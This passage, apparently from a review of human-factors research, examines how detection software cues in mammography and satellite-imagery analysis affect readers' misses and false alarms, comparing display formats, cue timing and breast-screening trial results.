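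The chapter adds a third possibility. A reader who knows the marks are coming may let a borderline case pass at first, expecting CAD to flag it if it matters. If CAD marks nothing, the first decision stands. This reader follows the instructions by never dropping a finding because a mark is missing, but still misses more cancers than they would without CAD.

Some evidence on these explanations comes from the British trial's forms, on which readers drew each feature they noticed and rated how suspicious it was. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) compared these drawings with an expert's record of where the cancers were. They excluded the cancers that every reader had recalled both times, which left 45 cancers with 82 visible signs.

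| Signs of cancer | Number | Change with CAD in share noted at all (points) | Change in share rated suspicious (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by CAD | 48 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Not correctly marked | 34 | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| All | 82 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Readers drew fewer of the unmarked signs, which suggests that they failed to search for or notice them. If they had only changed their minds about the signs, they might still have drawn them but given them lower ratings. The forms don't show for certain which happened, because a reader who sees something and decides it is harmless may not draw it.

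These figures are better evidence of cause than the 2004 comparison because the same readers judged every case both ways, in random order. The losses are also much smaller. CAD marked 59% of these signs, but by the break-even formula it needed to mark 75% to avoid reducing the number that readers noted. The small overall decline was not statistically significant, so the two real effects did not show in the trial's average.

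The forms also show that readers made about one in seven recalls of women with these less obvious cancers because of a harmless spot. This happened exactly as often with CAD as without it. The hit rates from 2004 include any such recalls, so they probably overstate how often readers found the cancer itself.

The handbook chapter also describes an American study by Taplin and colleagues, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. According to Patient Care, their hit rate on unmarked cancers fell from 37.4% to 30.1% with CAD, while their hit rate on marked cancers hardly changed (82.7% and 83.1%). Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software. Even without CAD, their hit rate on unmarked cancers was less than half their rate on marked ones, so CAD mostly missed the cancers they needed help finding.

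### Strong readers had more to lose

In their reanalysis of the British trial, Povyakalo and colleagues ranked readers by their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate when reading without CAD. Of the 15 difficult cancers, most of which CAD had missed, the top six readers found 40% unaided and the other 44 found 29%. With CAD, the top six's rate fell 14.5 points to about 26%, which erased their advantage over the others.

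That is a loss of about 13 correct decisions out of 89. The other 44 readers gained about 32 correct decisions out of 1,977 on the easier cancers. CAD thus helped weaker readers slightly with cancers they usually found anyway, but it seems to have hindered the few readers most likely to catch the cancers it missed.

The 2008 analysis partly supports this pattern. It ranked readers by their combined performance with and without CAD, which avoids the bias of selecting readers who happened to do well unaided. The best 10% to 20% of readers again seemed to do worse with CAD on moderately difficult signs of cancer. But CAD had marked these signs correctly, so missing marks cannot be the reason. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks distract these readers, or that these readers have seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful spot makes them less suspicious of it.

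### Correct marks that readers ignored

Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that readers also make too little use of correct marks. Eight radiologists read 300 cases, 66 of which had cancers missed in the clinic. They judged each case unaided, then again after seeing the CAD marks. They ignored 71% of the correct marks. This figure presumably covers only cancers they had not already reported, since the radiologists found well over half of all the cancers.

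An earlier account of the experiment, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, reports that radiologists found 58% of the cancers before seeing the CAD marks and 64% after. Of the 69 cancers in the set, the average radiologist missed about 29 unaided. The figures imply that CAD correctly marked about 14 of those and that the radiologist accepted 4. Radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if CAD had marked the cancer in only one of the two X-ray views that showed it. Nishikawa explained that these cancers are often very subtle.

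Some of this disregard was reasonable, because CAD also made about 600 false marks, over 40 for each correct mark on a cancer the radiologist had missed. The radiologists dismissed nearly all of the false marks, and the number of healthy women they would have recalled rose only from 76 to 85 out of 234. But they each still passed over about 10 cancers after CAD had marked the right place.

The same reader can under-use marks and over-rely on their absence. In the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled, CAD left only 27% of healthy films (by their count) unmarked. If such software marks 90% of cancers, a marked film has only about 1.2 times the original odds of cancer, while an unmarked film has a little over a third of the original odds. A reader who has learned this from experience will dismiss most marks but still find an unmarked film reassuring. Telling that reader either to trust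 the software more or to trust it less would correct one error and worsen the other.

### Deep-learning software

Recent studies test readers with software that gives an overall assessment as well as marks, or instead of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. HealthDay (2023) reports that its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that when the system later suggested a wrong rating, radiologists at every level of experience gave significantly fewer correct ratings.

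This is evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice, but it does not directly test uncued targets. A wrong rating gives the reader a false answer, whereas a reader who sees no box has to infer that nothing is there. The closest parallel in imagery analysis is a recognition system that labels a missile launcher as a truck, not a detector that fails to box the launcher.

In their 2026 review, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues write that less experienced radiologists are especially likely to assume that no AI finding means no abnormality. Experience may well reduce the problem but does not remove it. The readers Taib and colleagues tested in 2026 were highly experienced, and their median hit rate still fell by 32 points on cancers that commercial software had missed.

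Taib and colleagues measured a larger drop than the 21 points from 2004, though the two results are hard to compare because the cases and readers differed. Better software could plausibly increase the loss on each uncued target. On the figures above, the absence of a mark from the older CAD cut the odds of cancer on a film by a factor of 2.7. The detector in the satellite example flags far fewer empty images, and the absence of a mark from it cuts the odds of a target by a factor of 8. A reader who adjusts sensibly to the better detector will therefore miss a larger share of the targets it overlooks, though it will overlook fewer targets if it also has a higher hit rate.

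## Experiments on how cues are displayed

A box usually looks the same whether the location it marks scored far above the detector's threshold or barely passed it. If correct and false marks look alike, a reader who has dismissed many false ones has little reason to examine the next one closely. This may help explain why the radiologists tested by Nishikawa and colleagues ignored so many correct marks. Changing only the display can give readers more of the detector's information.

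### What a threshold throws away

Most detectors compute a score for each place they examine. A plain box reduces that score to two values, marked or unmarked. A likelihood alarm, which grades its warnings (for example "possible", "likely" and "almost certain"), shows roughly how high the score is. A graded tint or heat map colours each place according to its score, so it also shows differences among places that would not get a box.

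In the earlier example, a detector flagged 90% of the satellite images with a target and 20% of those without one. If its scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, the same 1,000 images can be split into four grades instead of two.

| Detector's score | Flagged? | Images | With a target | Chance of a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 22 | 5 | 23% |
| Medium | Yes | 185 | 4 | 2.2% |
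| Low | No | 298 | 0.8 | 0.28% |
| Very low | No | 495 | 0.2 | 0.03% |

An analyst with time for only 22 images could choose the ones with high scores, which include half of the targets. A random choice of 22 flagged images would include about one target.

Grades should help a reader less in deciding what a single object is than in deciding where to look. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, a reader and a yes-or-no detector, each with a d′ of 1, together reach about 1.3. If the detector gave its full score instead, they would reach √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, provided that its errors were independent of the reader's and the reader weighed both sources perfectly.

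### Soft highlighting in digit searches

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared graded shading with all-or-nothing shading. In the first experiment, 25 online volunteers had 15 seconds to find and click on ten 2s in a 10-by-10 array of handwritten digits. A simulated detector gave each digit a random score that tended to be higher for 2s, and digits with higher scores appeared darker. The detector's d′ ranged from 0, which made the shading meaningless, to more than 9.

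Even a weak detector, with a d′ of 0.75, seemed to help. Volunteers found eight targets in 10.7 seconds with its shading and 11.4 seconds without, but took about the same time to find the first five. Kneusel and Mozer warn that they tried several measures before concluding that the weak detector helped.

In a second experiment, participants searched for a single 2 in an array of digits. Without shading, each additional digit added about 30 milliseconds to the search. Shading from a detector with a d′ of 2.56 cut this to 16 milliseconds. The benefit grew with the size of the array, so the shading was speeding up the search itself.

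The third experiment added a two-level display, which showed all digits scoring above 0.5 in the same dark shade and all others in the same pale shade. The detectors were weak, with a d′ between 0.75 and 1.25. With graded shading, volunteers found more targets in the same time, by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations.

Volunteers in these experiments knew how many 2s to find, so they had no reason to give up early. In a fourth experiment, the array contained zero, one or two targets, and people pressed a button when they thought they had finished. With better detectors, they finished faster and, when there were two targets, missed fewer. Random shading seemed to increase misses. This experiment had no two-level display, and Kneusel and Mozer did not report separately how often people missed the 2s the detector had made pale.

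### Soft highlighting on satellite images

Kneusel and Mozer then used a real neural network and greyscale satellite photographs of American towns, with McDonald's restaurants of the classic design as the targets. The network examined small patches of each photograph. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 89% of the patches with a restaurant and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the others. But each photograph contained so many patches that it still received an average of six boxes, at most one of which could be correct.

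Volunteers saw the photographs unmarked, with red boxes, or with a red tint that deepened as the network's score rose. In the first of three experiments, every photograph contained a restaurant, and people clicked until they found it. In the second, a third of the photographs had no restaurant, and people could give up. In both experiments, a wrong click set off a buzzer but did not end the search. The third experiment allowed only one answer per photograph.

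| | No highlighting | Boxes | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong clicks per photograph | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Second: restaurants found | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Second: time spent on empty photographs | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Third: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |

The tint worked better than the boxes in all three experiments, but much of people's success in the second experiment came from being able to guess repeatedly. When they were allowed only one answer, they found about half as many restaurants with either form of highlighting.

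In the second experiment, Kneusel and Mozer looked separately at the restaurants that scored below 0.5, about a quarter of the total. People found more of these with the tint than with boxes or no highlighting. However, a restaurant scoring 0.4 had no cue in the box display but a faint tint in the tinted one. Restaurants scoring close to zero would have had almost no tint, and Kneusel and Mozer did not analyse those separately. The tint may therefore have reduced the number of uncued targets without making people any better at finding the ones that remained.

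Boxes did not measurably reduce detection of low-scoring restaurants, although Kneusel and Mozer had expected them to. Perhaps people kept looking elsewhere because most boxes were wrong, and wrong clicks had little consequence for them. Boxes with higher precision could have produced a different result.

The third experiment gives the fairest comparison because people had to commit to an answer. Both forms of highlighting increased false alarms on empty photographs, with no reliable difference between them. Kneusel and Mozer calculated a d′ of 1.90 without highlighting, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with the tint, compared with about 2.0 to 2.2 for the network alone. However, by the paper's formula, these values and the hit rates in the table imply that highlighting roughly halved false alarms, which contradicts the reported increase. The higher hit rate with the tint is better evidence than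 the d′ values, but it was only just statistically significant.

### Does the grading itself help?

A tint changes the appearance of the ground, while a box draws a hard edge around it, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the number of levels. Kneusel and Mozer discuss an experiment by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe that avoided this problem by using rings in both displays. Volunteers searched for a target among clusters of coloured dots. In one display, rings were either present or absent. In the other, every cluster had a ring whose shade depended on a simulated detector's score. Volunteers did better with the graded rings.

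The advantage was modest and was similar whether targets appeared in half of the displays or a tenth. In another experiment, graded marks still beat plain ones when they appeared only on clusters above the detector's threshold. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from distinguishing strong marks from weak ones. Existing software could do this by colouring its boxes according to score, but targets below the threshold would still have no cue.

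Radiologists had considered a simple version of this idea much earlier. In *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks*, Ridley reported on a 2005 conference talk by Shalom Buchbinder, who proposed that two grades of CAD mark could stop radiologists from dismissing some correct marks.

Other experiments have found little benefit from more detailed cues. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, repeated their blue-or-orange dot task with an aid that gave its answer along with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third experiment, the aid showed its confidence in words, with or without a visual scale. Performance was similar with every format and again matched some of the least efficient models.

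This does not directly contradict the satellite results. Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers had nothing to search for, so a grade could not guide their eyes. Every format also gave some indication of strength, so Bartlett and McCarley were comparing ways of expressing a grade, not comparing a grade with a plain box. They measured how well people combined two sources of evidence, whereas most of Kneusel and Mozer's measures reward finding the target quickly.

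The null result still matters after the search, when an analyst has found a boxed object and must decide what it is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gives similar evidence from a task in which people chose between uninhabited vehicles with advice from an automated aid. Information about the aid's confidence did not improve their decisions about when to follow its advice.

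People's use of an aid can also depend on which accuracy statistic they are told. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) told some operators how often a decision aid's outputs were correct, and told others its hit rate and its rate of correctly dismissing non-targets. The first group relied on the aid more appropriately and scored higher. The share of a detector's boxes that are correct is its cue precision, so telling analysts only the hit rate could lead them to trust the boxes too much.

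### Messages beside the image

Some newer mammography software recommends whether to recall a woman without necessarily marking a location. Unlike boxes, these messages don't draw the eye to one spot or cover any tissue, so *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested whether they would avoid the over-reliance that boxes cause. In each of four experiments, 36 to 39 student volunteers searched 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer.

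In two experiments, a message appeared only on mammograms that the simulated software flagged for cancer. It read "Cancer Present" in one experiment and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, mammograms that were not flagged also carried a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy mammograms, so only 18% of its warnings were correct.

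Volunteers generally missed a larger share of the cancers that the software had not flagged than of those it had, and they raised more false alarms on healthy mammograms that were flagged. The gap in misses was wider when every image had a message, and when the messages used the word "present" rather than "likely". Patterson and Kunar treat this gap as a measure of over-reliance. However, the gap also widens when a warning helps people find flagged cancers, and no group searched without the software, which would have helped separate the two effects. Some gap was also justified, because the odds of cancer were four times as high with a warning as without one.

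People missed the fewest cancers overall when the words "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious mammograms. False-alarm rates were similar in all four experiments. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this way of showing the cue with medical readers.

The evidence for showing messages only on flagged images is stronger than the evidence for wording them with certainty. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when messages appeared only on suspicious mammograms than when every mammogram carried one, even though the absence of a warning gave them the same information as the words "Cancer Absent". The wording made no reliable difference to misses on average. When warnings appeared alone, "Cancer Likely" did worse than "Cancer Present", partly because people missed more cancers with the "likely" warning than with no message, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. The "likely" wording did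 not have this effect when every image carried a message.

A definite warning that is wrong four times out of five may also lose its influence over time. These volunteers took part for about half an hour and received no feedback during the main task, whereas an analyst would see the same warning turn out to be wrong for months. For imagery, the results are a reason not to label unboxed ground as clear, because the label could add to the reassurance that a missing box already gives.

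### Badly placed, missing and spurious boxes

A detector can also find a target but draw its box in slightly the wrong place. Developers often train and compare detectors on how closely their boxes fit, but *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) found that misplaced boxes mattered less to users than missing or spurious ones. About 36 online workers tested each display by counting the sea creatures in aquarium photographs. The overlap between each misplaced box and the correct one was half the total area the two covered.

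| Display | Average counting error | Time per image | Trust score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3.7 | 18.6 s | – |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |
| Equal numbers of correct and false boxes | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
| Correct dots | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 57.7 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 s | 63.7 |

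Shifted boxes did not reduce accuracy or trust, though people took about 13 seconds longer per image. Missing and spurious boxes significantly increased counting errors compared with correct boxes, but average errors were lower than with no marks.

Counting is not a sensitive test of box placement, because people can count the boxes without checking what each one surrounds. Placement would matter more to an analyst who has to give a vehicle's coordinates or tell which of two adjacent vehicles a box refers to. The experiment also cannot show how many of the unboxed creatures people found, because someone who overlooks one fish and counts a rock as another still gets the right total.

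Missing boxes reduced trust even more than they reduced accuracy, but half the boxes were missing, which is easy to notice. If a detector missed one creature in twenty, people might keep trusting it and search less for the ones it missed.

Small dots at the centre of each creature halved the counting error compared with correct boxes. De Witte and colleagues suggest that overlapping boxes form new rectangles that people may count by mistake. Tightly parked aircraft or trucks would create the same clutter, so dots may suit an analyst who is counting them. But a dot could cover the details needed to identify a small vehicle.

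### Heat maps and wrong advice

Some heat maps show which parts of an image most influenced the software's overall assessment, not how likely a target is at each place. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues that tested whether such maps help radiologists resist wrong advice.

Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. They read the set first unaided, then with the software's suggested ratings, and finally with both the ratings and heat maps. Sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the ratings by one category. The radiologists saw the advice before making their own judgement in half of these readings and afterwards in the other half.

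| Altered advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when shown before the reader's judgement | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Caused a wrong revision when shown afterwards | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Without heat maps, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice most often, 41.7% of the time when it came first. They also improved the most with heat maps, with the rate falling to 20.0%. Even with the maps, the most experienced radiologists made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

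Every radiologist used the heat maps last, after reading the same examinations twice, so practice or growing suspicion of the software could have produced some of the improvement. The odds of following advice shown first fell by 44% in Pesapane and his co-workers' statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, compared with 62% in the raw counts. With only six readers, the differences by experience are especially uncertain.

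The way the researchers created the errors may also have biased the results in favour of the maps. If they altered the ratings but left the maps unchanged, a map could have contradicted the false rating beside it. In a real miss, the software's rating and map come from the same faulty analysis, so the map may highlight nothing at the cancer's location. An analyst could then take the blank area as further evidence that nothing is there.

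## Experiments on when cues appear

A reader who sees a cue before forming an opinion may judge the image differently from one who sees it afterwards. Delaying the cue could help readers find uncued targets, because they search at least once before learning which places are unmarked. It could also make correct cues less useful. Designers can test this trade-off without changing the detector.

### Four arrangements

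| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The software sorts images before anyone reads them | Misses due to haste, if readers spend the saved time on the images they keep | Loss of every target in a discarded image; a hasty look at images ranked low |
| Cues appear with the image | Search, recognition and decision errors on marked targets | Neglect of unmarked ground; dismissal of unmarked objects; acceptance of false cues |
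| Cues appear after a first reading | Marked targets that the reader overlooked or dismissed | Rejection of correct cues by a reader who has already decided; a less careful first search |
| Cues appear only where the reader asks | Decision errors at places the reader already suspects | Dismissal of a real target when the software shows no mark there |

Cues that appear only where the reader asks for them cannot correct a search error, because a reader never asks about a place they haven't noticed. If readers never reach the low-ranked images, sorting has the same effect as filtering them out. None of the experiments below tested sorting, and the main evidence on it comes from breast-screening programmes that sort mammograms by AI score.

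### Marks before or after a first reading

Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004) compared marks shown from the start with marks shown after an unprompted reading in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*. Radiologists detected fewer of the unmarked masses when the marks were present from the start, while the later marks had little effect. The project plan, summarised by Grantome, called for single-view mammograms and four simulated detectors that differed in the share of masses they marked and in their number of false marks.

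If late marks do little harm because they have little effect, they also do little good. That would fit the results of Nishikawa and colleagues, whose radiologists also saw the marks after first reading the images without them, and ignored most of the correct ones.

Kunar (2022) compared the same two arrangements with rarer targets in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Twenty untrained volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement, 10% of which contained a cancer. As in the earlier mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues, 60% of the cancers had a correct box, 20% had a misplaced one and 20% had none. Only about one box in five marked a cancer. In the delayed arrangement, volunteers answered "present" or "absent", then saw the mammogram again with any box it had and answered a second time.

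| Cancers missed | Boxes from the start | Boxes after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct box | 6% | 11% |
| Wrong box or no box (implied) | 41% to 64% | 26% to 36% |
| Overall | 29% | 21% |

The ranges in the middle row are inferred from the overall rates. The lower figure in each range applies if the overall rate is a simple average of the rates for the three kinds of image, and the higher figure applies if the average is weighted by the number of images of each kind.

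Delaying the boxes clearly reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place. When the detector marked nothing, the difference between the arrangements was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not yet support delay for those images.

Kunar suggests that volunteers who had seen nothing at first took a late box as a sign that they had missed a cancer. If so, some of the improvement is not real, because a volunteer who answered "present" because of the wrong patch still scored a hit. But greater trust in late boxes should also have increased false alarms on boxed healthy mammograms, and these false alarms were about equally common in both arrangements. A simpler explanation is that volunteers found some of these cancers during the first look and kept their answer. Asking them to click on the cancer would have shown which explanation was right.

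The better arrangement also depends on how many targets the detector marks correctly. Delaying the boxes raised the miss rate by 5 points for correctly boxed cancers and lowered it by roughly 15 to 28 points for the others. If those figures held for other detectors, showing boxes from the start would give fewer misses overall with a detector that correctly marked more than about 75% to 85% of targets. The rates would probably change, though, as readers learned how good the detector was.

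Working radiologists provide some evidence on early cues, although the cues came from people rather than software. AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* describes a study of 109,596 women in which some radiologists could see warnings from radiographers while reading and others could not. Radiologists who saw the warnings recalled 2.4% of women, compared with 2.1% for those who did not, but they did not find more cancers (6.4 and 6.5 per 1,000). That is about three extra unnecessary recalls per 1,000 women. The researchers recommended showing the warnings just after the radiologist's interpretation, but the study did not test this.

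### Cues on request

In another experiment, Kunar let volunteers decide after their first answer whether to see the boxes. They asked to see them on only 34% of mammograms. Compared with showing the boxes from the start, misses rose from 26% to 32% and false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

Both changes probably occurred because volunteers saw fewer boxes. They asked for them on 40% of the mammograms with a cancer and 35% of those without. That difference could easily be chance, so volunteers were not good at recognising when they needed help. Most of the correct boxes presumably never appeared. When volunteers asked and saw a box on a healthy mammogram, they raised more false alarms than when boxes appeared automatically. Another problem with the experiment is that Kunar discarded 14% of the responses as too fast or too slow. In her comparison of early and delayed boxes, she urged volunteers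 to take their time and discarded 1%.

In that experiment, a request revealed every box on the image. A Dutch group instead built a workstation that shows the software's finding only at the place where the reader clicks, as an outline coloured by level of suspicion, along with a score. They tested it in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) with four screening radiologists and five other people trained to read mammograms. The 120 cases included 40 cancers that the original screening had missed.

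The average share of cancers that readers located at false-alarm rates up to 10% rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it. Most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, who went from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists went from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of them did worse. The researchers calculated that the radiologists would have reached 32.7% if a fixed formula had averaged each reader's scores with the software's at the places the reader reported. The radiologists may therefore have given the software too little weight even when they had asked for its opinion, but with only four of them the difference could be chance.

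Click records show that, on average, the radiologists never opened 305 of the software's 546 false marks, so they avoided most of the distraction. But they also neither opened nor reported an average of 6.5 of the 41 correct marks, about one in six. The software had found those cancers but had no way to alert the reader. An analyst using such a system would get no help finding a vehicle in a part of the scene they never examined.

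Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, compared queried marks with ordinary ones. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, including 80 with cancer. In one session they could query places in the images. In the other they recorded their findings before and after switching on all the marks. On the same kind of measure, but for false-alarm rates up to 20%, readers scored 0.57 unaided, 0.57 after switching on the marks, and 0.62 with queries.

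According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, readers found 91% of the cancers when they queried the CAD system and 84% when it showed ordinary marks. The queried marks came with a suspicion score, while the ordinary marks were plain outlines. The advantage could come from the score, from seeing fewer false marks or from receiving the information while still deciding. Hupse and colleagues changed all three together, so their result supports the whole design but does not isolate the effect of timing.

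Neither Dutch result shows separately what happened to the cancers that the software missed. A reader who queries a real cancer and sees no mark could dismiss it for that reason. Drew and colleagues' letter-search experiment, which showed the detector's output only at selected places, gives some reassurance because the detector's misses did no measurable harm there. According to AuntMinnie, this display helped slightly when targets were rare and not at all when they were common. Kunar notes that Drew and colleagues rewarded good searching with points, which may have encouraged people to use the cues.

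### Committing to an opinion first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-rays of dogs. The radiologists recorded which of 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, were present. The AI scored each finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers.

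Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who saw them later. The contrast is clearer near the AI's threshold, where flagged and unflagged findings had similar scores. With early output, radiologists reported 48% of findings just above the threshold (scores of 60% to 65%) and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. With delayed output, they reported 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. The extra 13 points are probably due to the flag itself, since the delayed group had formed its opinions before seeing any flags.

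Timing made much less difference to how often radiologists missed findings that the AI had also missed. Among the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, the early group missed 27% of those the AI had wrongly not flagged, and the delayed group missed 25%. The standard errors were 4 and 7 percentage points, so the results don't rule out a moderate effect. The list may also have reduced these misses because it named every unflagged finding, although radiologists could leave the default answer of "no". An analyst has no such list to draw attention to an unboxed vehicle.

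Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings by urgency after seeing the results. Early flags made radiologists more likely to report non-critical findings (76% of those flagged, compared with 65% when the flags came later), but barely affected how often they reported findings that needed immediate care (67% and 65%). They suggest that radiologists put more effort into judging the critical findings. If analysts behave similarly, early cues would influence a routine count of trucks more than the identification of a missile launcher, though analysts can take extra care only over a launcher they have noticed.

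### The cost of reading first

The obvious drawback of delaying cues is the extra time, which several of these experiments measured, though never on large scenes. Kunar's volunteers spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and half a second on the second. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the delayed group took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray and the early group took 152, but reading times varied so much between radiologists that the study could have missed a real slowdown. With queried marks, the radiologists at the Dutch workstation took 73 seconds per case instead of 70.

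Returning to a box on a mammogram takes only a glance, but an analyst who has finished searching a scene of many square kilometres would have to navigate back to each box and zoom in again. Showing the boxes for each part of the scene as soon as the analyst has searched it would reduce that extra work, but none of these experiments tested this.

Researchers have also measured how often readers ignore late cues. In Kunar's experiment, volunteers missed correctly boxed cancers nearly twice as often when the box was delayed, even though they always saw it before their final answer. The delayed group of veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised about one in twenty of those that disagreed with the AI. They were right to keep some of their answers, because only 52% of the AI's flags were correct. But the AI was right on 94% of all findings and the delayed group on 90%,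 so these radiologists probably missed some useful corrections.

Radiologists' reluctance to change a first opinion also protects findings that the AI fails to flag. Only 18 of the 70 changes removed a finding that the radiologist had reported and the AI had not flagged, or about 2% of such findings by a rough calculation from the published percentages. Writing down a first opinion therefore seems to stop readers from dismissing an unmarked target, though it cannot help with one they never noticed. But readers do not always keep their first opinion. In the heat-map study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists without heat maps made a wrong revision in about a third of the cases where they saw altered advice after giving their first opinion. They were reconsidering one overall rating per case, which may be easier to change than an answer on a long list.

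Reading the image first can also be unpopular. The delayed group called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the early group, and felt that it helped their speed less. At the end, they rated their willingness to use such a tool at work 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the early group, though with so few radiologists this difference could be due to chance. Analysts who dislike the extra step may skip it or rush the first reading.

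Readers may also search less carefully at first because they know that help will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2019), which found that people covered less of the image before expected cues than when they expected none. That finding doesn't show how many targets people missed because they searched less. Kunar argues that her own results count against this concern because delayed boxes led to fewer misses overall. But she compared delayed boxes with boxes shown from the start, not with a search where volunteers expected no help. Volunteers who expected delayed boxes could have searched less than they would have alone and still missed fewer targets than volunteers distracted by early boxes.

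This possibility also affects the Dutch comparison. Hupse and colleagues measured the "unaided" score in the first part of a session, when readers knew they could soon switch on the marks. If knowing this made readers less thorough, part of the apparent gain from queries came from a lowered unaided score. A fair test would give the same images to readers who expect no cues, and compare their hit rate with the hit rate of first answers from readers who expect them.

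## Trials and routine use in breast screening

Breast-screening programmes have used detection software on images from hundreds of thousands of women, so they provide the largest body of evidence on detection cues in practice. The older software brought little or no benefit in routine use. Programmes using deep-learning software have found more cancers, but few report separately on the cancers the software did not mark.

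### Counting misses without knowing the truth

Nobody in a screening programme knows at the time which women have cancer. Researchers therefore wait and use cancer registries to count interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round. The readers' hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers plus the interval cancers.

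Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so not every one is a reader's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report visible signs on the screening mammograms in 37 of 119 Swiss cases (31%), a somewhat higher share than in the older reviews. The interval cancer count also leaves out some misses, because a slow-growing cancer that a reader overlooks may not be found until the next round, where it counts as a success.

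The hit rate also depends on how long researchers follow women after screening. The larger of the two American studies below followed women for up to a year and put the hit rate without software at 87%. A Swedish trial with two years of follow-up put it at 74%. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 British study with 39 months of follow-up, it was 44% for the first of the two readers. Readers and programmes differ too, but with longer follow-up, researchers count more cancers that may not have been visible at screening. Hit rates are therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies.

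### One reader with CAD against two readers

British programmes normally have two people read each mammogram. The CADET II trial, led by Fiona Gilbert, tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to two readers, one reader with CAD, or both. Most women had their mammograms read both ways, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same cancers.

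In the trial, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The reader with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. Both hit rates are too high because the 227 cancers include only those that at least one method found. The trial also didn't test one reader without CAD, so we can't tell from its results how much the software added.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* reports that CAD marked 80% of the cancers. That leaves about 45 unmarked. The two readers found 29 cancers that the single reader missed. CAD had correctly marked 68% of these, so the single reader passed over about 20 marked cancers and 9 unmarked ones.

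The account is less clear about the 28 cancers that only the single reader found, but CAD seems to have marked 84% of them. If so, the single reader found about 80% of the unmarked cancers, compared with about 90% for the two readers, and slightly more of the marked cancers (89% compared with 87%). Over-reliance on CAD would produce this pattern. But one unaided reader would probably also find fewer unmarked cancers than two, so the pattern does not show that CAD did harm.

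The readers most often ignored correct CAD marks on tissue distortions, the sign CAD was worst at finding. According to *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading*, CAD marked every cancer that appeared as specks of calcium and 87% of those that appeared as masses, but only half of the cancers that distorted the surrounding tissue. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* reports that readers ignored 5% of correctly marked masses but four of seven correctly marked distortions.

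### Routine use in the United States

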